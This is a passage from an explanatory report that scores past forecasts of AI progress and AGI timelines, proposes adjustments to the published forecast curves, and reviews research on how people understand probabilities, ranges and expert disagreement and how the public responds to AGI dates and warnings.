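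Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability someone gave and what happened (counted as 1 or 0). Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had predicted waits one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had predicted waits shorter by the same factor. Their forecasts were therefore better than either alternative, but only slightly better than always saying 50%. Levermore warns that some of his judgements about which milestones AI had met were subjective.

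These scores are now more than three years old, and AI has since progressed quickly in the areas where experts had already underestimated progress. Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared across the surveys, 15 had later predicted dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. Some of that shift was unavoidable, because a milestone that people expected in 2019 and didn't get needed a later date. But many researchers were pushing their dates back just before progress in language models sped up.

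Most of the 2023 forecasts can't be scored yet. Respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tune a language model without help by 2028. AI systems can now complete many software tasks that take a skilled person a working day or more, so both milestones may already be feasible.

### The 2022 tournament, scored

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the probabilities that forecasters had given to what actually happened on four tests of AI:

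| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score it reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score it reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

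All four outcomes happened despite being given low probabilities, which is harder to attribute to chance than a single miss would be. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four. They weren't independent, since better language models contributed to each one. But however closely the outcomes were linked, the chance of all four couldn't have been higher than the smallest figure, 2.3%. The same two calculations for the experts give about 1 in 500 and 8.6%. The experts were therefore less surprised than the superforecasters, but both groups had expected much slower progress.

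Forecasters had also underestimated AI progress in an earlier contest. In mid-2021, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters to predict the best score on the MATH benchmark by June 2022. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they predicted 12.7% and that many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model scored about 50%. In Steinhardt's follow-up contest for 2023, the forecasters' predictions were again too low, and those of AI experts were lower still.

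The tournament forecasters were too optimistic about physical technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. The 2016 researchers were similarly too optimistic about laundry-folding robots.

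The tournament scores don't help much in deciding whose long-range views to trust. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and the most accurate participants did not share a particular view of the long-term risks. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Combining everyone's answers made the forecast much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

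### LEAP forecasts that events caught up with

LEAP's forecasters had seen the surprises of 2022 to 2025, and some of their forecasts were still too low. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, they predicted the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the median forecast for 2030.

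The test set had only 15 problems, so that result is less dramatic than it sounds. A reader commented that GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, while the previous best models had solved one each, three in total. On a test this small, a model that could solve a third of all such problems might easily score anywhere from 13% to 53%. The panel also disagreed widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

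In April and May 2026, the panel forecast AI's time horizon at an 80% success rate. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this passed the public's forecast and came within 18 minutes of the experts' and 24 minutes of the superforecasters', with more than seven months of the year left.

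Part of the problem was old information. METR had evaluated Mythos Preview in March, so a model with about twice the published horizon already existed when the panel began answering. Anyone forecasting from public results is likely to start a few months behind. When horizons double every four to seven months, that lag matters a lot for a forecast of the same year but very little for a forecast of 2050.

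The longer-range answers are harder to explain this way. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings, or six months from March 2026 at the faster rate and ten at the slower one, so the trend would reach eight hours between autumn 2026 and early 2027. The experts must have expected the trend to slow sharply. They could be right, but in the 2022 tournament, extending the trend gave more accurate forecasts.

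### Forecasts that were too early

Other forecasters have expected progress too soon. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing estimated that machines would pass his conversation test 30% of the time by 2000, and they didn't. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh studied five famous AI predictions, including the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field, and found that experts were generally overconfident. More recently, Elon Musk suggested that AI would probably surpass any single human by the end of 2025. By most people's standards it didn't, and most researchers in the Cybernews poll don't think AGI exists yet.

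*AI 2027*, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a better test because it contains many detailed predictions. The team first graded progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at closer to 75%. An event that the scenario placed two years after publication would take about three years and one month at 65%, or two years and eight months at 75%. These grades are the team's assessment of its own work. The scenario was never the team's median forecast, so falling behind it doesn't make the team's probabilities wrong. Still, at 75% of the pace, a three-year forecast would be a year late, which is a much smaller error than the LEAP panel's on LiveCodeBench Pro.

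Members of the AI Futures Project have changed their forecasts a lot. According to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2070 in 2018. Eli Lifland's median was 2032 in December 2024, then 2031, 2033 and 2035 over the following year. He had reasons for each change, including corrections to the team's model. But a four-year difference between two forecasters doesn't mean much when someone who works on this full-time can change his median by that amount in seven months.

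### What benchmark surprises imply for AGI

If forecasters keep underestimating AI's progress on benchmarks, their AGI dates are plausibly too late as well, because the same people make both forecasts, presumably from the same view of how fast AI is moving. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025 and a 1% chance to AGI by 2030. AI has since won gold, so the AGI estimate probably needs revising too.

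Superforecasters' probability of AGI by around 2050 has roughly doubled since 2022, so the current figures already include part of the correction for the 2022 errors. Moving the 2026 dates earlier because of those errors corrects for the same mistake twice. The LEAP results are better evidence that the present dates are still too late, but there are only a couple of them, and one depends on 15 programming problems.

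The main reason for caution is that AI can improve a lot on a benchmark without improving much at a whole job. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years, and that test questions leak into training data. Companies also work hard to raise the scores they advertise. In a trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their own projects when they used early-2025 AI tools, yet they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The trial shows that an impressive AI system can be less helpful than its users think, but the tools it tested are now out of date, so it doesn't measure how useful current ones are.

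Superforecasters make this distinction themselves. In another LEAP survey, their median date for AI beating them on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill, was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. But many forecasters doubted that this would mean much, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). Many of the questions are about weather, sport or financial data, where fast access to data helps more than judgement. New AI systems also get a try every two weeks, so one could eventually win by luck. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to play down their AI rivals.)

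AI has exceeded expectations most in mathematics, text and code, but when AGI arrives depends on the required abilities that AI learns last, and these vary with the definition. LEAP's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, while HLMI also includes physical tasks, where forecasters have sometimes been too optimistic. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between problems that need a lot of work, whose timing people predict fairly well, and problems that need a new idea, whose timing people predict poorly. The benchmark surprises are good evidence that AGI will come sooner if it only needs more of the same work, but much weaker evidence if it needs a new idea.

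So the benchmark record is a reason to move AGI dates earlier, but not by anything like the size of the benchmark errors.

### How far to adjust the published curves

One way to make the adjustment is to start from the LEAP experts' overall chances of AGI and mix three possibilities, in which progress towards AGI takes half as long as they think, as long as they think, or one and a half times as long. The slow case roughly matches how far reality fell behind *AI 2027* in the first grading. The table shows the result if the three are equally likely, and if the fast case gets 50%, the experts' own case 30% and the slow case 20%.

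| | Experts' figures | Equal weights | More weight on fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2039 | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| AGI by 2050 | 40% | 44% | 50% |
| AGI by 2065 | 60% | 61% | 67% |
| Median year | 2057 | 2055 | 2050 |

The weights are a matter of judgement, and the calculation interpolates linearly between the experts' figures. But for any sensible choice of weights, trusting the experts less raises the chance of an early arrival more than it moves the median. A reader who accepts these weights could reasonably raise the experts' 20% chance of AGI by 2039 to between 25% and 30%. To move the median to 2030, the reader would have to be almost certain that the experts' dates are too late, and nothing in the record supports that.

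The AI Impacts curve for HLMI needs less widening because it already includes the disagreement between researchers. Its answers are nearly two years old, which suggests a date earlier than 2042, but HLMI includes physical work, which suggests a later one. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so it makes sense to leave the median at 2042 and allow several years either way.

Dates from the AI Futures Project need the opposite correction, to later dates, because progress has been slower than its *AI 2027* scenario predicted. But the team has revised its forecasts several times since publishing the scenario, so multiplying its current waiting times by one and a half would probably overcorrect.

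## How people understand probabilities and long time periods

A forecaster who gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 must explain that estimate to people who rarely work with probabilities. Researchers have begun testing how the public responds to AGI dates, but most of the evidence comes from weather, climate, medicine and intelligence work. In these fields, people understood numbers better than words such as "likely", though they often misunderstood what a percentage referred to. They also took a small yearly risk more seriously when they heard the total risk over several decades. Sources usually lost little trust when they gave a numerical range, but lost more when they admitted uncertainty vaguely.

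These fields have track records, which AGI lacks, so some of the results apply to AGI dates better than others.

### Words and numbers

In March 1951, American intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls that a State Department official asked him what odds he had meant. Kent said 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the sentence. Although they had agreed on the wording, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

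Kent asked only a few colleagues, but Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. The analysts largely agreed about some words, such as "probably", which 90% of them put within 10 points of 75%. They agreed less about "serious possibility", for which only 49% came within 10 points of the most common answer. Policy officers tended to assign the words lower probabilities than analysts did.

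Two of Wark's smaller results are awkward for anyone who talks about "a substantial chance of AGI in the next few years". Respondents split over whether "next few years" meant two to three years, two to four or two to five. And 36% refused to put any number on "a substantial portion", while the most common answer was 20% to 50%. (Wark ran the survey informally, and colleagues may have compared answers.)

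The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tried to solve this problem by defining its terms. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested the definitions on 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois. The volunteers read 13 sentences taken or adapted from an IPCC report and estimated the probability that the authors had in mind. Some saw only the words, some could also look up the definitions, and others saw a numerical range beside each word. The table compares the median answers of people who did and didn't see the ranges in the text.

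| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median answer without ranges | Median answer with ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | More than 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | More than 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Less than 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Less than 10% | 33% | 17% |

People interpreted the more extreme terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, especially "very unlikely". The typical reader who wasn't shown the probability ranges took it to mean one chance in three. Printing the ranges reduced the share of estimates outside the IPCC's meaning from 53% to 41%. Letting people look up the definitions helped only slightly.

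Larger studies have found the same pattern. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu 2016) describes a survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Every sample read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and printing the probability ranges raised correct readings from 27% to 40%. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues found in *Verbal probabilities* that people who had to click to see the definitions did so only about one time in eight.

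Wintle and colleagues repeated the test with 924 people, using sentences from US intelligence reports. They asked each person for the lowest and highest probability the authors could have meant, then measured how far that range overlapped with the official one. The average overlap was 32% for words alone and 66% with the numbers in brackets. Putting the numbers in a separate table or a pop-up was little better than using words alone.

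AGI forecasts probably have the same problem with words, made worse because forecasters share no official definitions for readers to look up. Giving the number is an easy improvement. But these experiments only tested whether people understood the intended meaning. A reader may understand a forecast of 40% and still think the forecaster is guessing.

The event being forecast also needs a definition. Budescu and colleagues found that people took "likely" to mean a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about a four-metre rise in sea level. They suspect that the vagueness of the first event contributed, although the events also differ in other ways. "AGI" is vaguer than either, as its competing definitions show.

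Phrases for low probabilities can also direct attention to different outcomes, even when people take them to mean the same number. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues reported eight preregistered experiments in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025). In one, 481 people in the UK took both "unlikely" and "a small possibility" to mean roughly 20%. The researchers then asked them to choose the best ending for a sentence about a possible flood. When the flood was described as "unlikely", 97% chose a reason why it wouldn't happen, compared with 20% when it was described as "a small possibility".

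The LEAP experts' figures imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. A journalist could accurately call that "unlikely" or "a one-in-five chance", but readers would probably picture a world without AGI if they read "unlikely" and a world with it if they read "a one-in-five chance".

### What the percentage refers to

A psychiatrist used to tell patients that Prozac carried a 30% to 50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many patients thought something would go wrong in 30% to 50% of their sexual encounters. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) uses this story to show that a probability is ambiguous unless people know its reference class, the set of cases the percentage refers to.

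Researchers asked 750 people in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Meteorologists mean that when conditions are like today's, it rains the next day in three cases out of ten. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose this meaning, but only a fifth to a third of the people in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens did. The most common answer in the European cities was that it would rain for 30% of the day, while others thought it would rain in 30% of the region. A few people in New York and Berlin thought that three in ten meteorologists expected rain.

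People who had spent a larger share of their lives with probabilistic forecasts were only slightly more likely to choose the correct meaning (a correlation of 0.2).

The result may overstate the public's confusion. The correct option said that it would rain "on 30% of the days like tomorrow", which sounds odd even to someone who understands the forecast. When people explained the forecast in their own words, many simply repeated that there was a 3 in 10 chance of rain, which isn't wrong. The misreadings also made little practical difference. On average, people who chose the correct meaning would take an umbrella when the chance of rain reached 56%, compared with 54% for those who chose time and 51% for those who chose region.

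People could misread "a 40% chance of AGI by 2050" in similar ways. They could take it to mean that machines will do 40% of jobs by then, that AI is 40% of the way to human ability, or that 40% of experts expect AGI by 2050. These errors could matter more than the ones about rain. Someone who expects machines to take 40% of jobs is preparing for a partial change they see as certain, while the forecast describes a much larger change that may not happen.

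Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend stating the reference class, which is harder for AGI because there are no similar centuries to count. A young woman in Athens suggested wording that would work: "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow." A forecaster could likewise say that AGI arrives by 2050 in 40 out of 100 equally plausible futures. This explains what the number means, but nobody can check whether 40 is right the way they can check a rain forecast.

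### Admitting uncertainty

Experts sometimes worry that people will trust them less if they admit how uncertain they are. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. One version gave only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Another added a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third left out the range and said that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". These were the average ratings:

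| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with a vague statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Neither of the small differences between the first two rows was statistically significant. Compared with the estimate alone, the vague statement reduced trust in the number by 0.75 standard deviations and trust in the writers by 0.28. A second experiment replicated the loss of trust in the number but not in the writers.

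The second experiment also varied the width of the range, from half the original to twice the original. This had no significant effect on how uncertain people thought the number was, perhaps because they couldn't tell whether a range of 142,000 unemployed people was wide or narrow.

These experiments concerned present or past facts, whereas an AGI date is a prediction. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) provide a closer comparison in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They first repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. A range slightly reduced trust in a hospitalisation figure but didn't affect trust in its source. They then showed 2,309 people in the UK figures for either current or future deaths, and the range had very little effect on trust in either case. Vague statements of uncertainty could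 reduce trust in both the numbers and their source. However, Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a range for future COVID-19 deaths lowered trust in scientists.

Ranges for AGI are much wider. Even if AGI arrives this century, the median LEAP expert gives it only a 50% chance of arriving between 2039 and 2065. Readers might reasonably conclude from such a range that experts don't know very much, and no study of unemployment figures can show how much trust that would cost. But the experiments do count against saying only that AGI "could come sooner or later than expected". That costs trust and tells people almost nothing. (Some loss of trust is a sensible reaction to it, because readers have learned that the date is shaky but not how shaky.)

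Uncertainty estimates can also help people make decisions. In *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error*, Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc (2012) asked people to play the manager of a road-maintenance company and decide whether to pay for salt before a cold night. People who saw an uncertainty estimate as well as a forecast temperature made better decisions, trusted the forecast more, and were less reluctant to act when the forecasts became less accurate. Advice on whether to salt the roads didn't help by itself, but people did best when they had both the advice and the uncertainty estimate.

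A probability helps people decide whether a precaution is worthwhile. Suppose salting a road costs $1,000 and leaving an icy road untreated costs $6,000. Salting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of ice is above one in six, but a road manager can't work out that chance from a forecast of one degree above freezing. A median date for AGI likewise leaves out the chance of an early arrival.

The managers in Joslyn and LeClerc's study made many decisions and saw the results, so they could learn how far to rely on the forecasts. Someone who chooses a career or a research programme because of an AGI forecast may wait decades to see the result and won't get a second attempt.

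### One year or thirty

People easily dismiss a risk of 1% a year, though it adds up. If a house has a 1% chance of flooding each year, its chance of escaping for 30 years is

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

so the chance of at least one flood is about 26%. (It is less than 30% because some unlucky houses flood more than once.)

Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006), in *The role of affect and availability heuristics in risk communication*, found that people perceived more danger from flooding when the risk was given for a longer period, such as 30 years, than for one year. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) studied driving in *Accident probabilities and seat belt usage*. A single car trip had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disabling injury, but over 50 years and 40,000 trips the chance was about 33%. People who considered the lifetime risk were more favourable towards seat belts than people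 who considered one trip, though this doesn't guarantee that they would wear them.

*Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) reports six later experiments with real rewards, in which presenting a risk over a longer period made people more willing to protect themselves. The effect persisted when people made repeated decisions and saw the outcomes. But people paid less attention to the size of the probability when the period was longer.

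The same arithmetic works for AGI. If the yearly chance stayed constant from 2027, a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 would be equivalent to about 2.1% a year. The overall LEAP figures give a slightly more detailed picture:

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Average yearly chance if it hasn't arrived yet |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 to 2039 | 20% | 1.7% |
| 2040 to 2050 | 20% | 2.6% |
| 2051 to 2065 | 20% | 2.7% |

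Judging by the flood and seat belt studies, "about 2% a year" would sound less serious than "40% by 2050", even though they are nearly the same forecast.

However, a longer period might affect people's concern about AGI differently. A flood could come in any year, and a homeowner who hears about a 30-year risk probably expects to live through most of those years. "By 2100" gives a larger probability than "by 2050", but it may make AGI sound like something that will happen around 2100, when most of today's adults expect to be dead. The larger number could increase concern while the distant date reduces it, and the flood and seat belt results don't show which effect would be stronger.

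The yearly figures are also less meaningful for AGI than for floods. Engineers can estimate the chance of a flood from past floods, and a dry year barely changes the chance of a flood the next year. A yearly chance of AGI comes from somebody's judgement, and a breakthrough or a long pause in 2030 would change the chances for every year after it.

### Experts who disagree

Suppose two experts both say that the chance of AGI by 2050 is between 20% and 60%. Now suppose instead that one says 20% and the other says 60%. A listener who trusts them equally learns about the same amount either way, but people react differently. *Conflict Aversion* (Smithson, 1999) found that people generally preferred two vague sources that agreed to two precise sources that conflicted, and thought the conflicting sources were less credible.

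Professionals also react to disagreement among experts. In *Is imprecise knowledge better than conflicting expertise?*, Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) asked American insurers to set premiums for several risks. The insurers charged more when the probability was uncertain than when it was known. For floods and hurricanes, they tended to charge more when experts gave conflicting figures than when experts agreed on a range, but for house fires they charged less. Insurers have to set a price and can charge extra when experts disagree, but a member of the public who hears experts argue about AGI can stop listening.

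People may also infer disagreement from the wording of a forecast. In another experiment, Juanchich and colleagues told 802 people that the IPCC had made a prediction about global warming reaching 3°C, then asked how many out of 100 climate scientists would agree with it. The average answer was 42 when the IPCC called this "unlikely", 59 when it gave "a small probability" and 62 when it gave "a 10–33% probability". The gap between the first two is about 0.6 standard deviations, which is large for such a small change in wording. The effect depended on the subject, however. In a later experiment with 873 people, the wording had no significant effect on perceived agreement about winter rainfall, or about temperature when emissions were high.

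Juanchich and colleagues recommend wording that avoids a false impression of disagreement among climate scientists. But experts do disagree about when AGI will arrive, as LEAP's forecasts show. Presenting the panel's view as a single range from 2039 to 2065 would probably make it more credible, but readers could wrongly assume that most of the experts accept that range.

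## How the public responds to AGI dates

People who hear an AGI forecast usually have expectations about AI already, though their answers depend heavily on the question. American adults surveyed in 2018 and 2023 expected human-level machines much sooner than experts did, while most Swedes surveyed in 2024 thought machines would never do every job as well as people. When two political scientists told Americans that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, the date had little effect on how much people worried and no detectable effect on the policies they supported.

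### What people already expect

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018 for GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*. The Sentience Institute, which tracks American opinion about AI, asked about AGI in the 2023 supplement to its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza report the answers of 1,026 Swedes in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025). The fourth survey in the table is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 Americans published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI.

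| Survey | Event | Form of answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2018 | Machines do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person | A probability for each of three years | Medians of 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068 |
| United States, 2023 | "AGI" and "human-level AI", with no definitions | Time until arrival | Medians of 2 years for AGI and 5 for human-level AI |
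| Sweden, 2024 | Computers or robots can do all types of jobs as well as people | Will or won't happen, then a period | 28.4% said it will happen |
| United States, 2025 | "Expert-level AI", described at length | Whether it will be developed | 75% said it will be |

Zhang and Dafoe combined their respondents' answers using AI Impacts' method and got a 50% date of 2026. AI researchers had given 2061 two years earlier, but for a much stricter definition. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that the definitions explained the gap, partly because it was so large and partly because their pilot survey had also produced early dates. Neither reason is very strong. Researchers' own dates have since differed by 69 years depending on whether AI Impacts asked about tasks or occupations, so a change in the question can produce a gap that large. The pilot asked about computers with the intelligence of an average person,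 which is also an easy standard.

The answer format doesn't obviously explain the early dates either. Zhang and Dafoe asked for probabilities 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and AI researchers give later dates in that format than when they name the years themselves. However, the median of 54% for 2028 is close to even odds, and some people may answer "about 50%" when they mean they have no idea.

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median respondent to the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey expected AGI in two years, a date that passed in 2025. The median was five years for human-level AI, superintelligence and AI with feelings, so a "five-year" figure from AIMS could refer to any of these. The Sentience Institute left its terms undefined to find out how people understood them. Since respondents expected AGI three years before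 human-level AI, they presumably took "AGI" to mean something less impressive than researchers do.

The Swedes look far more sceptical, but they had to choose between "will" and "will not". If every respondent had put the chance at 40%, all of them should have chosen "will not", and the survey would have shown nobody expecting such machines. Zhang and Dafoe's format would have shown a 40% chance. The Swedish survey also asked about a harder milestone. Fors Connolly and colleagues point out that their question resembles the one researchers are asked about full automation of labour, for which they give their latest dates.

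The Swedes who did expect such machines didn't think they were especially far off. About 13% of the whole sample chose a date within ten years, and only 5.4% chose one more than twenty years away, even though the paper's abstract places AGI "beyond 20 years". The middle answer among those who gave a date was 11 to 15 years. So the Swedes disagreed mainly about whether it would happen at all. (Oddly, more of them expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, 33.9%, than expected machines that could do every job.)

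The Future of Life Institute's respondents first read a description of expert-level AI that named four companies working on it. The description also set a lower standard than the Swedish question, requiring expert performance across a wide range of tasks rather than in every job. The gap between 28% and 75% therefore can't be attributed to a difference between Swedes and Americans.

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey provides the closest thing to a public forecast of AGI's arrival from 2026, though it concerns software tasks rather than AGI. The public's median forecast was that AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success in 2037, seven years later than the experts' median. Yet for the end of 2026, the public's median forecast was three-hour tasks, almost as long as the experts predicted. The public's two medians imply that the length of tasks AI can complete will double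 about every seven years, far more slowly than it has recently. People often underestimate exponential growth, which could partly explain the slow forecast.

Other polls from 2026 found widespread worry about AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs, and a slight majority said it was developing faster than they had expected. In May, 65% of the 2,064 adults polled by CBS News (2026) expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while 18% expected an increase. In an Economist/YouGov poll the same month, 71% thought AI was moving too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reported that 64% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of experts.

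None of those answers is a date for AGI, and people seem to worry without one. The Sentience Institute argued in 2023 that if the public expects AGI within five years, policymakers should expect more support for AI legislation. That is plausible, but a survey taken at one moment can't show whether expecting AGI soon makes people want new laws.

### An experiment with three dates

In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Menon and Zhang (2025) tested how the predicted date affects public responses. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. One version put the arrival of this "transformative AI" in 2026, another in 2030 and the third in 2060. The fourth group, the control,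 received no timeline.

All participants then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were. According to *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), an article from Menon's university, UC Merced, they also rated their worry about losing work and their support for policies including retraining, a universal basic income, limits on automation and more funding for AI research.

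The experiment draws on construal level theory, a psychological account of how distance in time affects people's judgements. On this theory, a threat two years away should feel more concrete than one 36 years away. If concrete threats also make people want the government to act, support for the policies should have been highest in the 2026 group.

The results didn't follow that pattern. Shorter timelines generally raised neither concern about job loss nor support for basic income, limits on automation or retraining. Menon and Zhang also pooled the three groups that had read about a date and compared them with the control group. The pooled readers were more concerned about technological unemployment, but they were no more supportive of the policies. Of the three dates, only 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss by itself. (The university's article also has shorter timelines making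 people slightly more anxious, which is hard to square with the journal abstract.)

These results don't show that 2060 frightens people more than 2026, because one group can reach statistical significance while another narrowly misses it, even if their answers are nearly the same. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. By my calculation, a comparison between two such groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations, or eight percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect of the date, but it could easily have missed a small one.

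### Why the date made so little difference

Perhaps people didn't believe the early dates. In March 2024, 2026 was less than two years away, and many readers would have found it hard to imagine AI replacing teachers and nurses so soon. Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast raised worry because it seemed more credible, but they acknowledge that they didn't test how credible people found expert forecasts. Disbelief in the early dates also doesn't explain why the 2060 forecast raised worry without changing which policies people wanted.

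Another possibility is that the early dates weren't news. The median AIMS respondent already expects human-level AI within five years, and someone with that expectation learns little from being told 2026 or 2030. But in that case, being told 2060 should have reassured people, and it made them more worried.

People may have reacted to the prediction itself and paid little attention to its date. All three texts told readers that experts expected AI to replace workers in a wide range of professions. Most of the Swedes had probably doubted this, so they would have learned something important from any of the texts. That would explain why reading about any date raised concern, while an earlier date didn't raise it further. I think this is the most likely explanation, though Menon and Zhang's design can't confirm it.

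The focus on job loss may explain why concern didn't turn into support for policies. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone who thinks this way can become more worried about AI without wanting the government to do anything new.

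Menon and Zhang asked mostly about automation and unemployment, which also limits how far their result applies. A person who hears that AGI may arrive by 2030 might want stricter safety testing rather than a universal basic income. But hearing a date might not increase support for safety regulation much, because support for regulation is already high. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, nearly three-quarters of respondents backed slow, heavily regulated development.

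Finally, each person read one short text, once. Opinions about AI change over longer periods. According to Gallup (2026), the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31%, then rose to 39% in a year. The poll doesn't show what caused either change. Menon and Zhang note that their survey can't follow changes in individuals over time. Hearing an early date repeatedly might make it more convincing, or less so once the date arrives and the predicted changes haven't happened. For example, 2026 is nearly over, and schools and hospitals still employ teachers and nurses.

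The experiment gives campaigners little reason to quote the earliest date they can find. The early dates won no more support than 2060 did, and people may be less likely to believe a forecaster whose previous date passed without AGI.

### Which warnings people find compelling

Trippenbach and colleagues varied the subject of the warning rather than its date. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their local representative.

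Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did very well. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks the 18 messages against each other, so one would come first even if none of them would get people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group and didn't measure whether anyone later signed a petition or contacted a representative. Menon and Zhang's experiment is a reason for caution, because their texts about jobs, the theme that came first in this test, raised concern without raising support for policies.

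Three messages is also a small sample of what someone could say about a subject. One mental-health message, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, did badly enough to pull down the score for the whole theme. Without it, the theme scored about zero, meaning that people chose the other two messages as most compelling about as often as least compelling. A better-written warning about extinction might have done better too, but existential risk did poorly across so many groups that wording probably isn't the whole explanation.

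Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons why messages about extinction did poorly: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. All three are plausible, but ranking messages doesn't test any of them.

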